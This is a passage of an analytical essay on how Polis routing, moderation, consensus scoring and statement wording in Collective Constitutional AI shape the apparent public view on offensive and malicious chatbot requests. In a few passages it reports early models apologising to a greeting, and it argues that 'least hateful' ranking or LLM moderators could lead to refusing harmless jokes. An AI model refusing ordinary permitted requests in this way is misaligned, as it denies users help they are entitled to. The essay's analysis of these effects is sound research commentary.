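Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes. $E$, the statement's extremity, is the distance from the centre of the map to where a person would be placed if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. $E$ tends to be larger for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor is a bonus for new statements, which starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and approaches 1 as more votes come in. The chance that a participant sees $c$ next is the priority of $c$ divided by the total priority of all the statements she could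 still see.

Suppose two statements each have many votes and $E = 0$. Participants agree with the first 90% of the time and pass 5% of the time, so its priority is $(0.90 \times 0.95)^2 \approx 0.73$. They agree with the second 45% of the time and pass 15% of the time, so its priority is $(0.45 \times 0.85)^2 \approx 0.15$. Polis will show the first statement about five times as often. The second would be shown equally often if it were divisive enough to make its factor $(1+E)$ about 2.2 times the first's.

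Suppose a popular statement prohibits insults and a less popular one allows them on request. Participants may see the permissive statement at least as often as the prohibition if it splits the opinion groups sharply, but they will see it much less if its supporters are scattered across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* mentions only the first possibility, saying that divisive comments are more likely to appear. Gelauff, who derived the formula from the platform's source code, emphasises that agreement raises a statement's priority. With extremity held constant, a statement that all of its first ten voters agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that all ten disagreed with. After 30 votes the ratio is 961.

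Passes can be even more damaging. If the first five people to see a statement all pass, its priority falls to about 0.01, around a seventieth of the popular statement's, even with the bonus for being new. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that frequent passes suggest unclear phrasing, irrelevance or lack of focus, but acknowledges debate over whether expert opinions also attract passes because of their technical language. A careful exception to a popular rule could attract them too. Someone who likes the rule against slurs but has never thought about fiction may well pass on a statement about villains' dialogue.

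### Early statements and late exceptions

Exceptions are also at a disadvantage because people usually think of them after reading the rule, so they tend to be submitted later. Small and colleagues acknowledge that participants are more likely to see early statements, which are therefore over-represented in the votes. Early participants never see later statements unless they return, and only about 8.5% of participants in Gelauff's data demonstrably did. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* suggests that organizers stop accepting statements before voting ends, so that the last ones don't finish with only a few votes.

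The bonus for new statements helps here, because it gives a statement with no votes a priority of about 5, seven times that of the popular statement above. But it only affects what later participants see. A participant who agreed with "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" on the first day had no chance to vote on an exception that somebody added on the third day.

Showing a statement to fewer people doesn't in itself lower the percentage who agree with it. If those who see it are a fair sample of participants, 30% support will still appear as roughly 30%, with a wider margin of error. Routing weakens the evidence about what people meant more than it distorts these percentages. To find out how many supporters of a rule against insults would also allow an insult on request, an analyst needs people who voted on both statements. If each of the 1,002 participants voted on 34 of 275 statements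 chosen purely at random, only about 15 would have voted on any given pair. The number would be higher for two seed statements that were there from the beginning, and lower for an exception that was added late or that Polis seldom showed.

Fewer people would also have read the exception before writing their own statements. An early majority can perpetuate itself this way. If the first voters like prohibitions, later participants see more of them and may write more similar ones.

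Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, discuss a similar problem on platforms that show participants a ranked list of proposals. They report that no one has systematically tested ranking designs, but they see good reasons to expect the design to matter, since people searching the web give most of their attention to the top results and most never go past the first page. If a platform ranks proposals by approvals, a large group of like-minded users can push everything that smaller groups support far down the list. Ranking by date makes success depend on timing. They also see drawbacks in a random order, because people may see proposals that hardly anyone supports and lose the ability to draw attention to good ones by voting for them.

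They leave platforms like Polis, which show each user a small selection of statements, for future work, though they expect many of their findings to carry over. The findings may not all carry over, because a Polis participant has no first page to stop at and the lottery gives every admitted statement some chance of appearing. But $P_{\text{agree}}$ favors statements that more people agree with, as a ranking by approvals does, so the objection about large groups applies to that part of the formula.

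Salganik and Levy used an alternative. They noticed that if their website chose pairs uniformly, seeds would collect more votes than respondents' ideas simply because the seeds had been there longer. They therefore gave pairs with fewer votes a higher chance of appearing, with a cap so that no pair came up too often. Under this rule, new ideas catch up with old ones, and how people vote on an idea doesn't affect how often others see it. An organizer who cares more about measuring opinion than finding consensus might prefer this rule.

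Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis and do not say in their paper whether it kept the standard routing rule. They published the anonymised votes, so anyone can count how many people voted on each seed and check whether popular statements received more votes than others added at the same time. Until someone does, it would be wrong to assume that participants rarely saw the free speech seed, which may have been among the statements they saw most.

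Nobody seems to have run a randomised test of seeds, in which comparable groups start from different seeds on the same question. For routing, a bug has provided something close to an experiment. Gelauff found that it made Polis choose statements with equal probability from March 2025 to July 2026, as Polis had done by design before 2018. Comparing conversations from that period with others could show whether the usual rule leads participants to write more agreeable statements. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised one, because the conversations had different organisers, participants and subjects.

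## What is removed before and after the vote

Comment routing chooses only among statements that the organizer has admitted. During moderation, the organizer admits, rewords or rejects each submission. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. After the vote, the researchers scored the remaining statements and dropped those with too little support.

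### Strict and permissive moderation

The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* describes two ways to moderate statements in Polis. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a new statement only after the organizer approves it. Under permissive moderation, they can see it as soon as someone submits it, and the organizer can remove it later. In both cases, Polis doesn't tell a statement's author what the organizer decided.

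Suppose someone submits "The AI should write racist jokes if asked" and the organizer rejects it. Under permissive moderation, a few people may already have voted on it, which would give a rough idea of its support, but under strict moderation nobody will have. Statements that the organizer never reviews also stay hidden under strict moderation. Huang and colleagues do not say which scheme they used.

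People also aren't told when their statements are rejected. If the person who wrote the joke statement knew that a moderator had rejected it for its tone, he could try a politer version. Instead, he may well assume that other people are voting on it.

Moderation does help to measure opinion. The Computational Democracy Project points out that one nonsense comment can waste thousands of votes if thousands of people have to pass on it. Collective Constitutional AI collected 38,252 votes, or about 139 for each of the 275 statements. Spread over all 1,127 statements, those votes would have averaged 34 each, and the margin of error for a statement with 85% support would have doubled from about 6 percentage points to 12. A shorter list may also attract more votes in total. Gelauff found that participants respond to more statements when finishing the list looks achievable.

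### What the moderators removed

Huang and colleagues set their criteria in advance, based on existing guidelines for Polis. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were irrelevant, hateful, offensive or too badly phrased to understand. In Anthropic's announcement of the project, they also list proposals that were technically infeasible or about the product's capabilities rather than values among those removed. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, so Anthropic's staff did not decide case by case which proposals about their own chatbot the public could vote on. The researchers acknowledge that some decisions were subjective and that reasonable people could disagree with them.

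Polis doesn't require a rule against hateful statements. The sample rubric from the Computational Democracy Project covers spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea, but has no category for hate. The page with the rubric mentions profanity as a reason for strict moderation when organizers embed Polis in their own websites.

Moderation seems to have had fewer checks than the later steps. After the vote, three people independently worked out which statements to merge, and two people independently split statements into distinct ideas. Huang and colleagues describe no similar check on moderation, although it removed about three quarters of what participants wrote.

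They don't report how many statements they removed for each reason. They did publish the data from before and after processing, and a standard Polis export includes and labels rejected statements. According to *Datasets*, the documentation for a software library that loads Polis data, the exported file of statements has a column for the moderation decision but none for the reason. To count the hateful statements, someone would therefore have to read and classify around 850 rejected ones. Without that count, the number of hateful statements could be anywhere from a handful to several hundred.

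The number of rejections may also overstate how many ideas the moderators removed. The recommended way to split a statement in Polis is to reject the original and submit its parts as new seed statements. If Huang and colleagues reworded statements in the same way, each original would count as a rejection even though its idea went to a vote.

Removing three quarters is a lot, but perhaps not extraordinary. *Datasets* lists two statement counts for each of 25 Polis conversations. If the smaller count includes only the statements that organizers kept, the share removed ranged from nothing, in a Taiwanese conversation about online alcohol sales, to 79%, in one that the German political movement Aufstehen held in 2018. It was 29% in a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and 48% in a later one there. The Aufstehen conversation had 783 statements and more than 33,000 participants, so a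 high removal rate can occur without a very large number of submissions.

### The circularity objection

The claim that citizens want malicious and offensive preferences excluded implies both that people support rules against such content and that few people want a chatbot to provide it. When moderators reject offensive statements, the vote can still test whether people support the rules, because participants can vote against them. But it can't fully test how many people want the content, because the results will record little or no support for the rejected requests, whatever participants think.

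An analyst who then says "hardly anyone asked for this" may be mistaking the effect of the moderators' rule for a finding about the public. The exercise was supposed to show whether people want a preference filter, but the moderators in effect applied a small one to it. The filter was only partial, because it kept hostile preferences from being put to a vote but let the people who held them vote on everything else.

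How much they lost depends on how the moderators interpreted "offensive". A statement can ask for offensive content without being offensive. For example, a moderator could faithfully apply the published criteria and still admit "The AI may use slurs in a villain's dialogue", because it insults nobody. The researchers had seeded a statement in favour of free speech for offensive content, so they were clearly willing to let people vote on permitting such content in general terms.

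Malicious preferences are harder to express acceptably. "The AI should help users make people they hate feel worthless" has no swear words or slurs, but a moderator who rejects hateful statements would have good reason to reject it, because it is about hatred. A politer version would have to leave out the malice, and would then no longer describe the preference. The objection is therefore strongest for malicious preferences and weaker for the novelist's, although someone who wants racist jokes may well ask for them in a way that gets his statement removed.

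### Can moderation be defended?

Participants were free to vote against the statements condemning hate, so the votes are good evidence that there was no mass opposition to rules against hate speech. If half of the participants had objected to such a rule, it would have failed, however many hostile statements the moderators had rejected. The votes are much weaker evidence about people who agree with a rule in general but want an exception to it. Those people have no reason to vote against "The AI should not encourage hatred". To express their view, they need a statement of the exception to vote for, and moderators may have removed it.

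Even a vote against the rule would be ambiguous. One person might disagree because she wants hateful content, and another because he thinks the rule is too vague or would stop a chatbot from quoting a historical speech. An analyst could tell these two apart if both had also voted on an explicit request for hateful content.

The second reply is that moderation protects the other participants, which is a strong reason not to show everyone a slur. Participants had agreed to help choose rules for a chatbot, and some belonged to groups that a hostile statement might attack. It would be unreasonable to make them read such a statement so that an analyst could measure support for it.

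This gives organizers a reason to control what participants see, but they can still keep a good account of what people asked for. An organizer could reject a slur and still report how many submissions requested hostile content, or put the request into neutral words, such as "The AI should write jokes about ethnic groups if a user asks". Huang and colleagues say they already reworded statements wherever possible instead of deleting them. A reworded request might still upset someone, though much less than the original. It would also lose some of the original's meaning, so agreeing with it wouldn't be quite the same as agreeing with what the author wrote.

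Most of the rejected statements, though, were probably just spam and duplicates. Spam had been a problem in the pilots, and the screening questions reduced it but did nothing about duplicates. Participants who passed the screening wrote more than one statement each on average and typically saw only a fraction of what others had written, so they must often have repeated each other. Even after moderation, the researchers found six overlapping statements about avoiding harm and ten about objectivity or bias.

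If so, hateful statements were a small share of the removals. We can't infer much from that about how many participants would have supported a hostile request, because only one person has to submit a statement for everyone else to be able to vote on it. If the moderators removed 849 harmless duplicates and a single request for cruel messages, the request would be about 0.1% of the removals. It might still have had the support of 12% of the participants, or of nobody except its author.

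### Irrelevant statements and rewordings

Under the same criteria, the moderators also removed some statements that favoured harsher restrictions. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. They also rejected a proposal to restrict access to AI for people with a criminal record and to set it up to limit illegal uses. Both proposals go further against suspected wrongdoers than most of the final principles, which mainly concern what the chatbot says.

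Moderation may therefore have removed views at both extremes, from people who wanted a chatbot to help with cruelty and from people who wanted it to report or exclude anyone suspected of a crime. We can't tell from the rejected examples which loss was larger, so we shouldn't assume that moderation always made the public look more hostile to malicious users than it was.

Relevance depended partly on what the training method could do. Constitutional AI trains a model to prefer one response over another, so it can't give a model current information or a means of contacting the police. There is little point in collecting rules that the method can't use if the aim is to write a constitution. But someone who says that an AI should report crimes has expressed a view about how it should treat malicious users, whether or not a particular company can act on it.

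Excluding statements about product capabilities could also hide a compromise. Suppose someone proposes "Adults should be able to switch off the filter for offensive jokes". Many people might agree and also want the filter on by default, so the statement would be very useful evidence about how people want offensive jokes handled. But a moderator could fairly reject it because it describes a product setting, not a rule for the chatbot's conduct.

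Rewording keeps a statement but can change what it covers. For example, Huang and colleagues changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The original has no object, so it could apply to a chatbot that writes a harassing message for one person to send to another. The new version only covers how the chatbot treats its users. After the vote, the researchers turned it into an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which depends on how users perceive the response.

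The researchers presumably just wanted a clear sentence in the usual format. But the rewording could make a difference if a man asked a chatbot for sexually degrading messages to send to a former partner. The original statement arguably tells the chatbot to refuse. The final principle doesn't clearly do so, because the victim isn't a user and the man, who is, may not view the messages as harassment. Other principles in the public's constitution, such as those against bullying and causing harm, would probably still lead the chatbot to refuse. Even so, votes for the reworded statement are evidence about how people want a chatbot to treat them, and only indirectly about whether it should help someone mistreat others.

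Merging could also add things that nobody had voted on. Under one of the public's principles, the model should choose the response that "least encourages racism or sexism". None of the three statements that the researchers merged into this principle mentioned encouraging sexism. The researchers went beyond the votes by adding that idea, though most participants would surely have agreed with it, and merging shortens the list. The guide for Polis moderators recommends splitting statements with several ideas before a vote, because otherwise it is hard to know which part people agree with.

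### The second removal, by score

After the vote, the researchers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, which rewards statements that people support in every opinion group. Polis forms these groups by clustering participants who are close together on its map. In Collective Constitutional AI this produced two groups. Huang and colleagues took the score from Small and colleagues' description of Polis. For a statement $s$ it is

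$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+A_g(s)}{2+N_g(s)}$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, and $N_g(s)$ is the number in that group who voted on it, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates the share of a group that agrees, and the score multiplies these shares together, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

The added 1 and 2, which comment routing also uses, stop a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If all five voters in each group agree with a statement, its score is $(6/7)^2 \approx 0.73$. With four voters in each group, it is 0.69. Once each group has cast fifty votes, the adjustment makes little difference.

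The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.723, the score at which the list reached 95 distinct ideas, to match Anthropic's own constitution. They had not changed the training method and thought it was more likely to work on a constitution of similar length and density. They did not base the cut-off on a view about how much agreement justifies a rule. They had also considered keeping every statement and using the better-supported ones more often in training.

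With two groups, a statement scores 0.723 when about 85% of each group agree, since $0.85^2 \approx 0.723$. A rule can therefore qualify while 15% of each group disagree or pass. If those who voted on it are typical, that is about 150 of the 1,002 participants. If everyone in one group agrees, the rule can qualify with only 72.3% agreement in the other.

The published picture of the groups shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other. The total of 1,094 is more than 1,002, probably because the picture uses data from before the researchers removed invalid participants. The table uses these group sizes to compare some possible results, ignoring the small adjustment for the number of votes.

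| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Passes 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 73% | 100% | 83% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 95% | 75% | 88% | 0.71 | No |
| 90% | 60% | 79% | 0.54 | No |
| 12% | 12% | 12% | 0.014 | No |

A statement with 88% support can fail while another with 83% succeeds, because Huang and colleagues chose a score meant to prevent a large group from imposing its views on a smaller one. A statement's absence from the constitution is therefore poor evidence that most people opposed it. A permissive rule could have the support of nearly four people in five and still miss the cut-off by a wide margin.

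The score also protects a minority only if Polis has identified it as a group. Suppose 12% of participants like offensive content and are spread evenly across the two groups. Only 30% of them agree with a rule against insults, compared with 95% of everyone else. Agreement in each group is then about 87%, and the rule passes with a score of 0.76. If Polis had put the same 12% in a third group, leaving everyone else in the other two, the score would have been $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$, and the rule would have failed by a wide margin.

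Few people would want to give such a group a veto over rules against insults, but the example shows that the protection depends on how the software divides people into groups. Polis can report between two and five groups, and Gelauff found that the groups in an exported conversation can't be reproduced from the votes alone, partly because each new clustering starts from the previous one. Moderation can also affect the groups, because Polis distinguishes people only by their votes on the statements it shows them. Adding fifty hostile requests to a list of 275 might change the groups, though adding one probably wouldn't.

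### A hostile request with 12% support

To see how the two removals work together, suppose 12% of each group would support a request that an AI help users make people they hate feel worthless. The moderators reject it as hateful. If they had let it through, it would have scored $0.12^2 \approx 0.014$, or about 0.017 with the formula's adjustment, given 100 votes from one group and 50 from the other. The request fails either way, so the moderators' rejection changes only the evidence of what people think of it, as with the rejected request for insults in the first section.

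If the request had received the average 139 votes, about 17 people would have agreed with it, and an analyst could have reported 12% support with a margin of error of about five percentage points. After the moderators reject it, there may be no record of whether its support was 12%, 2% or 30%. All three figures are too low for the request to enter a constitution, but the difference matters to anyone claiming that citizens want malicious preferences to have no weight, because at 12% roughly one participant in eight wanted a malicious preference to be served.

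The lowest score among the statements put to a vote was 0.04, which corresponds to about 20% agreement in each group, so the organizers were willing to collect votes on very unpopular ideas. The published votes include how many participants wanted an AI to be an ordained minister. If the moderators kept the hostile request out of the vote, there is no record of how many participants would have supported it.

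Moderation could also affect how united the public appears. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between a statement's agreement and disagreement rates, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, and they concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. A hostile request with 12% support and 88% opposition would score 0.24, so rejecting it would hardly affect the result. One with 30% support and 70% opposition would score 0.60. How much moderation reduced the apparent polarization therefore depends on how popular the rejected statements were, which is hard to know after they have been removed.

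### Automated moderation and summaries

Language models could take over much of this work. According to Gelauff, the team behind Polis has considered using them to moderate, facilitate and summarise conversations. A model could check thousands of submissions quickly and apply the same instructions to all of them. It could also record a reason for every rejection, which would provide the count missing from Collective Constitutional AI.

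Using a chatbot as the moderator would introduce its own circularity, however. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive content, so if one of them screens proposals about offensive content before people can vote on them, the existing rules help determine which changes to the rules anyone considers. The model might also be too cautious. In early training runs, Huang and colleagues produced models that answered "hey" by apologising for having been inappropriate and harmful. They traced this to too much emphasis on harmlessness in training and corrected it. Current models are much more capable, so this is weak evidence about how well they would moderate.

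If we test a model by comparing its decisions with those of human moderators, a high rate of agreement could be misleading. Suppose the 1,127 submissions had included ten polite requests for offensive content, which the human moderators admitted and the model rejected. If they agreed about everything else, their overall agreement would be 99%, but the model would have removed every statement we could use to learn whether supporters of a rule against offensive content would accept exceptions. A useful test would report the model's errors on those requests separately. It would also need more than one human moderator, because if two people disagree about whether a request for racist jokes is offensive, agreeing with one of them doesn't make the model right.

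A summary can omit minority views that moderation kept. If it lists only the statements above the cut-off, it leaves out the 12% as completely as a moderator would, though their votes remain in the data. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which members of a nationally representative sample saw a summary from Polis or from one of two other algorithms. People felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, than by the one from Polis. The trial measured how represented people felt, so it doesn't show that Polis left out more minority opinions. It does suggest that organisers should compare several summaries of the same votes before describing one as what the public wants.

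## How statements about harm are worded

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes, among its 75 principles, instructions to choose the response that is "least toxic", "the least dangerous or hateful", and "most acceptable". Principles worded this way are very hard to vote against. Even someone who enjoys racist jokes in private could sincerely agree with them, because he may not think his jokes are toxic.

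### Words that condemn what they describe

"Hateful" both describes content and condemns it. Philosophers call such words thick, and call words like "bad", which only evaluate, thin. Calling a joke cruel implies that something is wrong with it. So if someone agrees that an AI shouldn't write cruel jokes, we still need to know which jokes she considers cruel before we can say what she wants the AI to refuse.

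People with the same language and laws disagree about what counts as hate speech. Mchangama and Geer describe how both sides in the United States reversed their positions during recent campus protests. Conservatives who had long complained that colleges didn't protect free speech said the protests were full of antisemitic hate speech and called for a ban. Many liberals who had supported more regulation of hate speech warned that crackdowns violated the protesters' rights. Both sides could have agreed throughout that a chatbot should not produce hate speech.

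The meaning of "harm" is unclear. According to *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, people now widely debate whether words can constitute harm at all. Huang and colleagues argue that because harms such as toxic language are subjective and depend on context, more people should get to say what harm means to them. But their participants mostly voted on statements that used the word, without being asked what they meant by it.

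The table sets some of the public's principles beside requests that people who endorse them could disagree about.

| Principle (shortened) | Request | Why one endorser might allow it | Why another might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous or hateful | A joke about a religion, from someone raised in it | It is affectionate | It invites contempt for believers |
| Least toxic | An insult aimed at an ex-partner, for a private diary | Nobody else will read it | It feeds the user's resentment |
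| Least nasty | A rude speech for a friend's birthday | The friend will enjoy it | It is still nasty |
| Least promotes harmful ideologies | A speech in favour of communism for a school debate | It is an exercise | It makes the ideology attractive |

Two people could endorse every principle in the first column and still disagree about every request in the second if they differed on what the principles cover.

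Anthropic's own constitution, printed in the same document, is often more specific about whose judgment counts. One principle favours the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive "to a non-western audience", and another favours the one least objectionable "if shared with children". An adult who writes crime novels has an obvious reason to vote against the second, but not against "least toxic", which leaves open who decides what is toxic. In training, the grader model applies the meaning of "toxic" it learned in its earlier training, not one supplied by the participants.

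The permissive seed statement on free speech also used loaded words. It was that the AI should protect free speech "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content", so anyone who agreed had to accept an unfavorable description of the content. But it also described restrictions the AI should avoid as "censorship", a word few people use for restrictions they support. It's hard to say which wording had more influence. A plainer statement, such as "The AI should write jokes about religion if a user asks", would have avoided both.

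### From "not hateful" to "least hateful"

When the researchers turned statements into instructions, they often turned a minimum standard into a ranking. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Any response that is respectful enough meets the original standard, but the instruction always favours the more respectful of two responses, even if both are polite.

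Suppose a user asks for a joke about a vicar who falls asleep during his own sermon. Hardly anyone would call the joke hateful. But if the grader has to choose the "least hateful" of the joke and a polite refusal, it will probably pick the refusal as long as it finds any difference between them. Enough comparisons like this could train a chatbot to refuse jokes that no participant wanted to exclude.

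Other principles work against this, such as those that favour the most creative, friendly or helpful response. Huang and colleagues left the trade-offs between principles to the model. They don't report that their chatbot refused jokes about vicars, so such refusals are only a risk. Still, people who voted to ban hateful content did not vote for as little offence as possible.

### Forbidding and not allowing

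The verb in a question can change the answer, even without a loaded word like "hateful". In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, some respondents answered "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and others answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first group said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second group said it should forbid them.

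If the two groups were alike, at least 21% of people would have said no both to allowing the speeches and to forbidding them. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Later work suggests that the wording effect comes mainly from indifferent respondents. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults. The data supported the idea that indifferent respondents answer no to whichever question they get because they don't want to endorse either a ban or permission.

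Schuman and Presser also confirmed the asymmetry in their 1981 book on survey questions. In *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), a meta-analysis of all the research since 1940, Holleman found that the asymmetry held across questions and experiments. It was quite large on average, but its size varied enormously.

In *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, Holleman (2006) concludes from experiments that "allow" and "forbid" questions are equally valid measures of the underlying attitude, but that people translate that attitude into a yes or no differently depending on the verb. Ten further experiments on what the answers mean suggested that extreme connotations explain only part of the gap. Answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions.

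In Collective Constitutional AI, a typical prohibition began with "The AI should not". This seems closer to "not allow" than to "forbid", so someone with no strong feelings about racist jokes could easily agree that an AI should not make them. A preference filter is more like forbidding, because it gives the preference no weight. If the asymmetry between these wordings also applies here, the votes overstate support for a filter.

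The difference could be large enough to change whether a statement meets the cut-off of 0.723. Suppose 86% of each opinion group agree that the AI should not write insults, which gives the statement a score of 0.74. If a stricter wording reduced agreement by 21 points, as in Rugg's experiment, 65% of each group would agree and the score would fall to 0.42. The drop would probably be smaller, because Rugg asked what a government should do about citizens' speeches, and few people think a chatbot has civil liberties. The effect varied so much in Holleman's analysis that finding its size here would take an experiment with the chatbot statements themselves.

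The verb may also affect how people think about a question. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which a total of 655 participants read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia, or barbecues in public places. When the question was about forbidding rather than allowing, participants' initial opinions had less influence on how they judged the arguments, and their attitudes changed more. Polis participants read short statements rather than arguments, so any such effect on them may be weak.

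### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Researchers usually test for it with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give opposite statements to random halves of a sample. Suppose 70% of one half agree that "The AI should refuse to write insults" and 50% of the other half agree that "The AI should write insults when asked". Those shares add to 120%, so if the halves are alike, at least 20% of people would have agreed with both. Some of them may have had different insults in mind, but others were probably just inclined to agree.

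The two seed statements about the common good and individual liberty are nearly opposites. It's hard to hold both views at once, so an analyst could use the published votes to count how many people agreed with both.

Some statements got very little agreement, so participants clearly didn't agree with everything. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, more likely added a few points to the agreement with each one. The seeds on malicious and offensive content favoured restriction four to one, so this would mostly have increased support for restrictions. The effect would matter little if every restrictive statement had a permissive counterpart, since both would gain. Testing restrictive and permissive wordings of the same statement could reveal whether this happened.

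Polis lets participants choose "Pass / Unsure" instead of answering yes or no. This follows advice in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's book to offer a "don't know" option when you want informed opinion. The button helps a participant who realises that she has no opinion. It helps less with "The AI should not be hateful", because she can be quite sure that she agrees without having thought about a hard case.

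### General principles and particular cases

In 1938, 96% of Americans polled by Gallup said they believed in freedom of speech. But according to Gallup's *Tolerance of Free Speech Had Its Limits*, only 40% would let radicals hold meetings and express their views, and only 36% would let communists do so. So at least 60% of the sample endorsed free speech in principle but didn't say yes to allowing it for communists.

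Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, studied this gap more systematically. They interviewed random samples of 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked first about five general statements, such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions", and then about ten specific ones derived from them. These included whether someone should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion, and whether a communist should be allowed to run for mayor.

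Between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with the general statements. None of the ten specific statements drew 90% agreement or 90% disagreement, in either city or in the two combined. On more than half of them, respondents were closer to evenly split than to unanimous. Almost everyone agreed that all citizens should have an equal chance to influence government policy. Yet even among highly educated voters, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote in referendums on tax-supported projects.

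Prothro and Grigg surveyed two university towns rather than the whole country. They chose the towns partly for their many highly educated voters, whom they thought more likely to agree. People's answers also differed from their actions. In the Tallahassee sample, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but when a Black candidate had campaigned there a few months earlier, white residents had made no effort to stop him.

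In both studies the general principle was permissive, and people became more restrictive when asked about a group they disliked. They might be more restrictive about a chatbot's jokes too, so people who endorse a rule against hateful content are not necessarily more permissive about actual cases. Mchangama reports that 71% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow people to insult the US flag in 2021, but only 43% would in 2024. Their tolerance of speech that offends religious beliefs fell by 14 points. Agreement with a general rule is therefore weak evidence of how many people would want a chatbot to write a joke about a religion, and that number may soon change.

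These studies also differ from the chatbot votes in an important way. Prothro and Grigg could accuse their respondents of inconsistency. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, then they should be able to vote on tax-supported projects. No similar argument works against someone who rejects hateful content but wants a joke about a religion, because she can deny that the joke is hateful. Her vote against hateful content implies nothing about the joke until she decides whether it is hateful, whereas a belief in free speech already has some bearing on whether a communist should be allowed to speak.

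### Who chooses the target

Changing the target of an insult can change people's answers even if the insult stays the same. Political scientists had a similar problem when measuring tolerance. In the 1950s, Samuel Stouffer asked Americans about the rights of communists, socialists and atheists. Later surveys seemed to show that the country had become much more tolerant by the 1970s.

Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1979), in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance*, suspected that much of the improvement in tolerance was an illusion. They argued that people can only tolerate a group they object to. A person who has stopped worrying about communists may let them speak without having become any more tolerant.

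So the researchers let respondents choose the target. Interviewers read out a list of ten groups, including communists, fascists, the Ku Klux Klan, the Black Panthers, and groups on both sides of the abortion debate. Respondents named the group they liked least, whether or not it was on the list, and then said whether they would extend political rights to it. Measured this way, tolerance had changed little since the 1950s. People had become more tolerant of Stouffer's groups, but other groups had replaced them as targets of intolerance.

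The choice of target groups also affected who looked tolerant. Stouffer found that more educated people were more tolerant. But the earlier surveys asked about left-wing groups, and Sullivan and colleagues point out that less educated people were the most opposed to those groups. When respondents could choose a group from the left or the right, the relationship between education and tolerance became much weaker.

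Their comparison over time isn't conclusive, because the surveys of the 1950s didn't let people choose the group they were asked about. It holds only if Stouffer's groups were roughly the ones people disliked most at the time, which the researchers thought might be true. Heterodox Academy describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers find a steady decline in intolerance and others, mostly those who use the least-liked group, call the decline illusory. Both sides can accept that the choice of group affects how much tolerance a survey finds.

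The same is probably true of rules for a chatbot. "The AI should not insult disabled people" would almost certainly get more agreement than "The AI should not insult politicians", and "The AI should not insult terrorists" might get less than either. The organizer's choice of target therefore partly determines how many participants agree. Writing "people" instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants may well picture someone they'd want to protect.

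The parallel isn't exact, because Sullivan and colleagues asked people to give rights to a group they disliked, while a rule against insults means giving up content they might want. An equally hard test would be whether a participant would give up insults about the person she would most like to insult, perhaps her former husband after a bitter divorce. Few of the votes tested people in this way, because the statements didn't mention such people.

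### What the polarization index measures

The low polarization among their participants led Huang and colleagues to suggest that public participation in AI development could "transcend partisan divides". Their polarization index for a statement is

$$\text{PI}=1-\left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}-\frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ includes passes. If 85% of voters agree with a statement, 10% disagree and 5% pass, the index is $1-0.75=0.25$, which was the median across all the statements. The researchers also calculated an adjusted index, multiplying the first one by the share of votes that weren't passes. In this example it would be about 0.24, and the actual median was 0.23.

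The median index is a reasonable summary of the votes, but it depends on which statements are in the pool. Suppose an exercise has 20 statements about particular jokes and insults, and participants split 70% to 30% on each. The median index is 0.60. The organizer then adds 30 statements such as "The AI should be kind", and 95% of participants agree with each one. The median for all 50 statements is 0.10, so the public looks much more united even though nobody's views on the jokes and insults have changed.

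The index also can't detect disagreement about what a statement means. If 95% of people agree that the AI should not write hateful jokes, the statement scores 0.10. The same people could split evenly on whether a particular joke about a religion is hateful, and a statement about that joke would then score 1. Including pass votes, as the adjusted index does, doesn't reveal this disagreement, because participants who understand "hateful" differently can all be confident in their answers.

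Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that people may agree "on the high level" but disagree about how to implement a principle, and that general principles may not be enough to specify behaviour in some contexts. They also say they tried to avoid strong claims that their participants represented the will of the US public. A low index is therefore compatible with the kind of disagreement they describe, but it can't be used to measure how much of it there was.

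### The shared core

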